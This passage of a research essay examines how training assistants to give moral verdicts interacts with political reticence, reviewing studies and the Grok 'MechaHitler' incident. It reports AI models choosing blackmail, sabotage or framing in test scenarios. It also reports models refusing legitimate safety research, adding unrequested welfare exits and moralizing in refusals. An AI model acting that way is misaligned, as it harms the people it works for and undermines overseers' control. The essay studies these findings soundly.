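The two-paragraph answer came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues, and the next best answer did so on 15%. The options did not include a refusal. A developer could turn the standard into a reward by using the lower of the two sides' approval scores. If each side gave a refusal 0.45, the refusal would score 0.45, slightly less than an answer that argued only one side, and the balanced answer would score 0.68.

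Collecting the scores is expensive. The study needed thousands of people to rate 1,600 answers, and Stray and colleagues suggest simulated respondents as a cheaper substitute. Balanced answers lose more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers, saying there were no "two sides of this coin".

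The format poses the greater risk of moral hedging. If training rewards one paragraph per side on every controversial question, the model could learn to answer questions about cheating the same way. The standard doesn't call for that, but the model would be trained only on the rewarded answers, so this design also needs training examples that give plain moral verdicts.

### Labels that describe the grader

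Sometimes developers have only flawed training data. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each example with a description of the standard behind it. When people use the model, the label describes a better standard, in the hope that the model will extrapolate to it.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on politically slanted articles, labelled from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. None of the articles was neutral. The model was then tested on Paired Prompts under "UNBIASED", a label that did not appear in its training data.

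| Version of the model | Even-handedness | Proportion of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% | 0.038 |
| Slanted articles, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 0.035 |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.005 |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.087 |

The correct labels helped, and the comparison with shuffled labels showed that extra text alone did not. But the model without any fine-tuning was the most even-handed, so the labels restored only part of the even-handedness lost through training on the slanted articles. Also, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles graded the answers.

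In a second experiment, the labels described how easily a grader would accept a user's wrong sum. The model endorsed wrong sums 21.6% of the time when an unseen label described a strict grader, compared with 47.9% without labels. The average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the labels and three in which it did not.

For political reticence, the label on partisan examples might be "the grader wants no side taken between parties", and the label on moral ones "the grader wants a plain answer". In deployment, a single label would have to cover both, such as "the grader wants no side taken between parties and plain answers on everything else". That combination would not have appeared in training, so the model would have to work out which half applied to each question. Contrast pairs train that skill directly, so labels are more useful as a supplement when some of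 the available data is too evasive to use unlabelled.

### Screening examples and steering during training

Persona vectors, the activation directions that correspond to traits, offer two further tools. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes using them to screen training data. A developer measures how far each training reply would move the model along a trait's direction, compared with the model's usual behaviour:

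shift = (*h* of training reply − *h* of model's own reply) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is an average activation and *v* is the direction. In the earlier two-number example, the direction from plain verdicts to hedged answers was (−2, 3). If *h* is (2, 3) for a training reply and (3, 1) for the model's own reply, the shift is 8/√13 ≈ 2.2. The full distance from a plain verdict to a hedged answer is √13 ≈ 3.6, so the shift is about 60% of that distance.

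Every reticent reply will score fairly high for evasiveness, because it is meant to withhold an opinion. The scores are therefore useful for comparing several reticent replies to the same question, and a developer could keep the one that sounds least evasive.

The other tool is preventative steering. The developer adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already produces the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. This is much like inoculation, but with a direction added to the activations instead of an instruction, and it could also remove the political reticence along with the hedging. Nadaf's version, which removed a persona subspace during training, stopped the broad misalignment but also the narrow behaviour.

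Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered three open models against sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) and looked for side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination was still at 77% at the highest steering strength. Over the same range of strengths, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on one benchmark. The steering affected refusals far more than the trait it targeted, and scores for general knowledge and coherence did not reflect this change.

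That change made the model safer, though much of it may have reversed damage from the training data. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, stayed at 48% on another and fell slightly on a third. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. A direction for moral hedging might overlap even more with refusal, since both involve holding back. Removing it could produce an assistant that gives moral judgments but also helps with harmful requests, so anyone who steers against hedging should also test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

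### Who decides what is settled?

All of these designs depend on someone deciding which questions are partisan and which are settled. That person has political views too, and the division varies with time and place. Some countries treat whether homosexuality is wrong as settled, though with opposite answers, while in others it is an election issue. *Clash of Languages* found that even a single model's neutral position depends on the combination of topic and language.

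The 50 topic pairs in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* show how much judgment goes into deciding which topics are counterparts. The researchers chose the pairs by hand, mostly from American politics. Some, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, are obvious counterparts. But the researchers also paired systemic racism with rugged individualism, and empathy with logic. Someone who regards systemic racism as an established fact would not accept that a fair assistant must describe it with the same warmth as a philosophy of self-reliance.

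Stray and colleagues propose choosing which positions an answer includes by counting the people who hold them. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population is *n*, it includes the position of any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With room for five positions, a view needs the support of a fifth of the population. The view that cheating blind customers is acceptable would not qualify. Under this rule, nobody at the company has to judge the arguments, but an answer can still include a cruel view because it is popular or omit a true one because too few people hold it. Hand's criterion avoids that problem because it depends on what people can reasonably believe, but it requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

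The best reply to the objection is that developers can't avoid a line between political opinions and moral judgments. If a company trains a model only on political reticence, with no moral verdicts, the line depends on how the model generalises, and the model might decline to judge slavery as it declines to give opinions on tax rates. If the company writes the line down and publishes it, people can at least criticise it where it is wrong.

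Developers also don't need to classify every question. They could include examples of reticence only for questions where the main parties' programmes conflict, and examples of verdicts only where, say, 95% of each party's supporters agree, leaving everything in between out of the training data. Panels in each country could check the lists of questions, and the company could publish them with a date. The training examples would then be cases whose classification almost nobody disputes, such as stealing from a patient or picking a party.

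This leaves the model to handle the questions in between on its own, including many of the moral questions people argue about. It also gives political parties some control over which questions count as settled. Suppose a party began to defend giving its opponents' voters false polling dates, and a third of the public came to agree. Under the 95% rule, the question would drop off the settled list, and the assistant might withhold its judgment just when a plain answer mattered most. The company could prevent this by keeping questions on the list once they were settled. But under that policy, an assistant in 1944 would have kept defending the imprisonment of Japanese Americans.

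## What could go wrong when assistants are trained to give moral verdicts

Examples that teach an assistant to condemn theft plainly could also teach it to judge too much. If withholding opinions can spread from elections to theft, stating verdicts can presumably spread from theft to elections. Reverse spillover is unwanted change of this kind, such as partisanship or preaching, that comes from training a model to state moral verdicts. It could take several forms:

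| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Partisan opinions | A user asks which party has the fairer tax plan, and the assistant names one |
| Moralizing that nobody asked for | A shopkeeper asks how to set up a till, and the assistant adds a warning about honest change |
| Moral refusals in new areas | A novelist asks for a scene in which a shopkeeper cheats a blind man, and the assistant declines |
| Verdicts that follow the user's framing | A shopkeeper says the customer should have counted his change, and the assistant agrees |

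Each needs its own test, since an assistant could be scrupulously neutral between parties and still preach to shopkeepers.

Training a model on one moral topic can change its attitudes on others. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents about animal welfare that never mentioned humans. The model also became more compassionate toward humans than a model trained on documents about urban density. Most people would welcome that change, but attitudes they don't want might spread the same way.

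### A model rewarded for arguing well

The most relevant experiment rewarded a model for good moral arguments, in the hope that a model that argues well would also judge well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took their dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A larger model wrote each situation *P* and its two competing duties, *D₁* and *D₂*, as logical statements. A solver program then checked that

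*P* ∧ *D₁* is possible, *P* ∧ *D₂* is possible, and *P* ∧ *D₁* ∧ *D₂* is impossible

so a character could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each one with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

Gemma-4 E4B, a small Google model, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then judged which answer in each pair was better argued, once in each order, making 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that did better in the comparisons received a higher reward, adjusted for length, with no check on whether their verdicts were right.

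The researchers tested the model before and after training on dilemmas, advice posts and fables that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to everyday advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
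| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one already in the prompt, such as a shopkeeper's claim that a blind customer is to blame for not counting his change.

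The training prompts asked for a philosophical scholar's view of dilemmas from old novels, but the model also became blunter with people who described everyday problems. Training on one kind of question therefore made it more willing to judge on another. Both kinds were moral, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also become more willing to give opinions about elections.

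The rise in framing acceptance is the least certain result, because the model graded its own answers. Grading by a larger Gemma model also showed a rise, of 4.3 percentage points, but the two models often graded the same answer differently, and nobody checked either set of grades against human ratings. The results for fables and for siding with the narrator needed no AI grader. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two variants, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, became about as consistent as the main version and sided with the narrator about four or five points more often.

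Prompting the model to be decisive had a similar drawback, even without any training. With four well-chosen sample answers in its prompt, the original model almost never gave indirect advice and sided with the narrator only 26.8% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

Users can also pressure a model into changing its verdict. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models two-option questions, then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the options. On factual questions, this pressure corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and reversed 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. The similarity of the moral figures is weak evidence that the models cannot tell good pressure from bad, because their first answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's answer key only 50.3% of the time,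 about what random guessing would give. If a model's answers have no relation to the key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it should work about equally well.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

Training on clear right answers might also give a model a political lean, even when none of the examples is about politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found this in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, including scientific ones, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually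 stronger in larger models.

Fulay and colleagues looked for a cause of the political lean and didn't find one. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed that part before training. They also tested whether the lean arose because false statements and right-leaning statements used similar phrases, but this seemed a likely explanation for only one of the four datasets. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

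These were small models by today's standards, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. A reward model's scores are also only indirect evidence of what an assistant tells users. Still, if statements about science can produce a political lean, statements about right and wrong plausibly could too.

There seems to be no direct replication, but later work has looked more closely at the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' political stances correlate strongly with the political content of their data. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the examples used for supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's stances on subjects such as immigration, and that later training on standard preference data changed them little. If that holds generally, a political lean in the reward model may matter less than one in the fine-tuning examples.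 *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean is unavoidable, but the many studies of left-leaning models it reviews can't by themselves show that.

A developer who writes moral verdicts should pay most attention to a finding about uneven data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. They trained three base models on mixtures that ran from no Democratic answers to nothing else, and measured

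agreement = matches with Democrats / (matches with Democrats + matches with Republicans)

On questions covered by the training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the model's agreement score tended to exceed 0.7. The models also leaned the same way on questions outside the training, though less strongly. Letting the models reason before answering largely prevented the exaggeration but not the lean.

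Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a lean from a model that already had one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers worked, but a common alternative, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, left the lean almost unchanged. It is therefore safer to keep lopsided verdicts out of the training data from the start. If a developer includes only verdicts that nearly everyone in both parties accepts, such as the one about the blind customer, there is no partisan imbalance in them for training to exaggerate. Even then, the result of Fulay and colleagues is a reason to check the model for a lean.

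### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a company loosening an assistant's restraint involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2025 Musk announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users to suggest "divisive facts" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated Grok's instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

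xAI apologised and blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. An outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that "deprecated code" had made Grok susceptible to users' posts.

The episode is weak evidence about training because xAI's account implies that the behaviour depended on the system prompt. However, xAI had an interest in describing the problem as easy to fix. Czopek thought Grok's training probably played a part too, but outsiders can't separate the two causes.

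The episode is better read as a warning about how to define candour. The instruction loosened Grok's restraint on controversial claims, where a politically reticent assistant is supposed to hold back. It did nothing to protect plain judgment on settled questions, and Grok got the question of whether Hitler deserves praise badly wrong. An instruction to condemn cruelty and theft while staying out of party politics would aim to preserve that restraint and protect that judgment.

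### Refusals and lectures

An assistant trained to give moral verdicts might also refuse tasks it finds distasteful, including tasks its developers never trained it to refuse. On the persona account, this could happen if the assistant learns to condemn cheating as part of a broader character that cares strongly about right and wrong.

Anthropic has shown that training an assistant to give ethical advice can also change how it acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate of bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant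 advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on a set of imitation test scenarios 28 times the size, although the assistant in those conversations never had to act on a dilemma of its own.

This is good evidence that training a model on how to advise people can change how the model itself acts. But the scenarios measured only harmful acts, so a model that had also started refusing legitimate work could still have scored well.

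Some Claude models refuse legitimate work on apparently moral grounds. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants at an AI company. None sabotaged the research, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research they called inappropriate or concerning, such as work to make models less autonomous. Models sometimes even declined to help train another model to give homework solutions instead of teaching advice.

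The two findings together don't show that the ethical training caused the refusals, because Souly and colleagues observed finished models and didn't vary their training. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5, which came earlier and learned from the imitation test scenarios, also refused often, so the advice conversations can't be the whole cause.

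*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers evidence against the idea that refusals grow out of a moral outlook. It compared the internal direction that controls refusal with directions for moral content and found that they had little in common in any of the models tested. Most of the refusal direction appeared only after pre-training. A model might therefore learn to state more moral verdicts without refusing more. Separate directions can still influence each other, though, so judging something wrong might trigger a refusal.

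Many needless refusals could come from ordinary safety training rather than from a moral outlook. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a correlation of 0.89.

Models often moralize when they refuse harmful requests, though the reason is less clear. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests and found that they gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals and cited the company's rules in only 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Even when the subject was suicide or self-harm, models criticised the request as wrong in about 40% of refusals, although clinical guidance advises against judging people in distress. The study used only harmful requests, so its figures don't show how often models moralize in response to harmless ones.

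Models also raise moral concerns when a request contains no hint of one. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked models to build experiments on other AI models, and some of these experiments involved impossible tasks. The requests never suggested that the tested model's welfare might matter. In the experiments with impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 still gave the tested model a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Some models voiced concern to the user or refused. An exit causes the researcher little trouble, and some researchers would welcome it, but acting on unprompted moral concerns could become tiresome in other work. Cassel and colleagues caution that such behaviour may reflect a general aversion to anything resembling harm.

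### How far a chatbot's view moves people

A bad verdict does more damage if users adopt it. The largest recent field experiment suggests that a chatbot has little influence when it covertly promotes a view in everyday conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

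| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The assistant had few opportunities for quiet persuasion. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

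That obstacle doesn't apply to moral verdicts, because the user has already raised the subject and wants an answer, as when someone asks "Was I wrong to keep the money?" But the larger figure probably overstates the influence of an assistant that answers in two sentences rather than conducting a campaign.

Open persuasion can also last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured actions on political topics as well as attitudes, and found that persuasion can affect behaviour too.

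The evidence on moral views is more limited. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral it was to do things such as promote a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make harsh ratings milder and mild ratings harsher. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.1, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts remained two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral discussion, which suggests they hadn't noticed its aim.

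Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the possibility that the ratings changed because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them again. The comparison chatbot is a harder problem. It didn't discuss the morality of the act at all, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the case for longer, whatever the other chatbot argued.

An assistant that agrees with a user may do harm even when it doesn't change the user's general principles. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite a study in which a single flattering exchange with an AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. An assistant that confidently sides with whoever is telling the story could have that effect on both people in a quarrel if each consults it.

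### Silence on a clear wrong, or a verdict on an open question

A developer has to weigh the risk that the assistant stays silent about a clear wrong, such as cheating the blind customer, against the risk that it gives a verdict on a question careful people still dispute, such as abortion.

One reason to tolerate an assistant that withholds moral verdicts is that a confident mistake can reach many users, who get no sign that it is wrong. A user who gets only a list of perspectives can still press for an answer or ask a friend. An assistant that takes sides on abortion may also lose the trust of half its users on everything else, including medicine and the date of the election.

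One argument for tolerating verdicts is that many people who ask for them have a personal stake, like an employee who wonders whether she is overreacting when her manager takes credit for her work. A balanced list of considerations can make the manager's excuse look respectable. Withheld judgment is also harder to detect, because users are unlikely to complain about a polite answer, while a verdict with reasons at least gives them something to argue with.

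A little arithmetic shows where the disagreement matters. Let *q* be the probability that a question is settled, *s* the cost of silence if it is, and *v* the cost of a verdict if it isn't. Giving a verdict is the better choice when

*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *v*, or equally when *q* > *v* / (*v* + *s*)

If giving an unwarranted verdict is as bad as withholding a warranted one, the assistant should give a verdict whenever the question is more likely settled than not. If an unwarranted verdict is four times as bad, the assistant should be at least 80% sure that the question is settled, and if it is nineteen times as bad, at least 95% sure. Whether it is wrong to cheat a blind customer is settled enough to pass all three thresholds. People who disagree about which error is worse can therefore agree that the assistant should give a verdict in that case. They will differ mainly over questions that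 are neither clearly settled nor clearly open, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

The harm done by a verdict or by silence also depends on the subject. An unwarranted verdict is especially harmful on a question that political parties are fighting over, because the assistant reaches so many people. When one private person has wronged another, silence does more harm, because there is a victim and hardly anyone's politics are at stake. It therefore makes sense to prefer silence on party disputes and verdicts on private wrongs.

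In the main experiment, the small Gemma model rarely made the first error. Out of 587 dilemmas with a clear answer, it called only five irresolvable before training and three afterwards. Training it to be more decisive therefore had almost no withholding to correct, at least in the experiment's two-option format, which may have hidden some hedging.

### Could training data reduce both errors?

Only adding moral verdicts to the training data could make the assistant more willing to judge in general. It would withhold judgment less often on theft, but it would also take sides more often on abortion. Training on contrast pairs, each with one partisan question and one settled question, could reduce both unwanted silence and unwanted side-taking.

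Reducing one of the two errors doesn't have to increase the other. With the four sample answers in its prompt, the Gemma model gave the bluntest advice of any version, yet it called 32 of the 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from five. A model can evidently become blunter in one setting and less willing to commit in another, so it might also be possible to reduce both errors.

Pairs about politics would do little for the other risks, which need examples of their own:

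| Risk | Two training questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Following the user's framing | The shopkeeper's account of the short-changing, and the customer's | The same verdict for both |
| Moralizing | "Was it wrong to short-change him?" and "How should I word my apology to him?" | A verdict for the first, and only help with the wording for the second |
| Moral refusals | A scene in a novel about a cheating shopkeeper, and a plan for cheating real customers | The scene for the first, and a refusal for the second |
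| Verdicts on hard questions | Who should get the kidney, and whether a surgeon may sell it to the highest bidder | What the choice depends on for the first, and a verdict for the second |

The replies should probably include reasons, since examples with ethical reasoning worked much better than examples that only showed good behaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding moral argument did not improve the Gemma model's judgment, but that model graded itself and could be rewarded for a well-argued mistake. At Anthropic, a model revised each reply against Claude's constitution, and leaving out that step raised the rate of bad conduct to 19%. Having an outside standard for the conclusion may explain the difference in results, although the two experiments used different models and measured different things.

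Nobody appears to have tested whether such data reduces both silence on settled questions and verdicts on open ones. A test would have to count the two errors separately and present each quarrel from both sides. If the model stayed silent less often but gave more verdicts on abortion, it would have become more likely to judge without getting better at telling settled questions from open ones.
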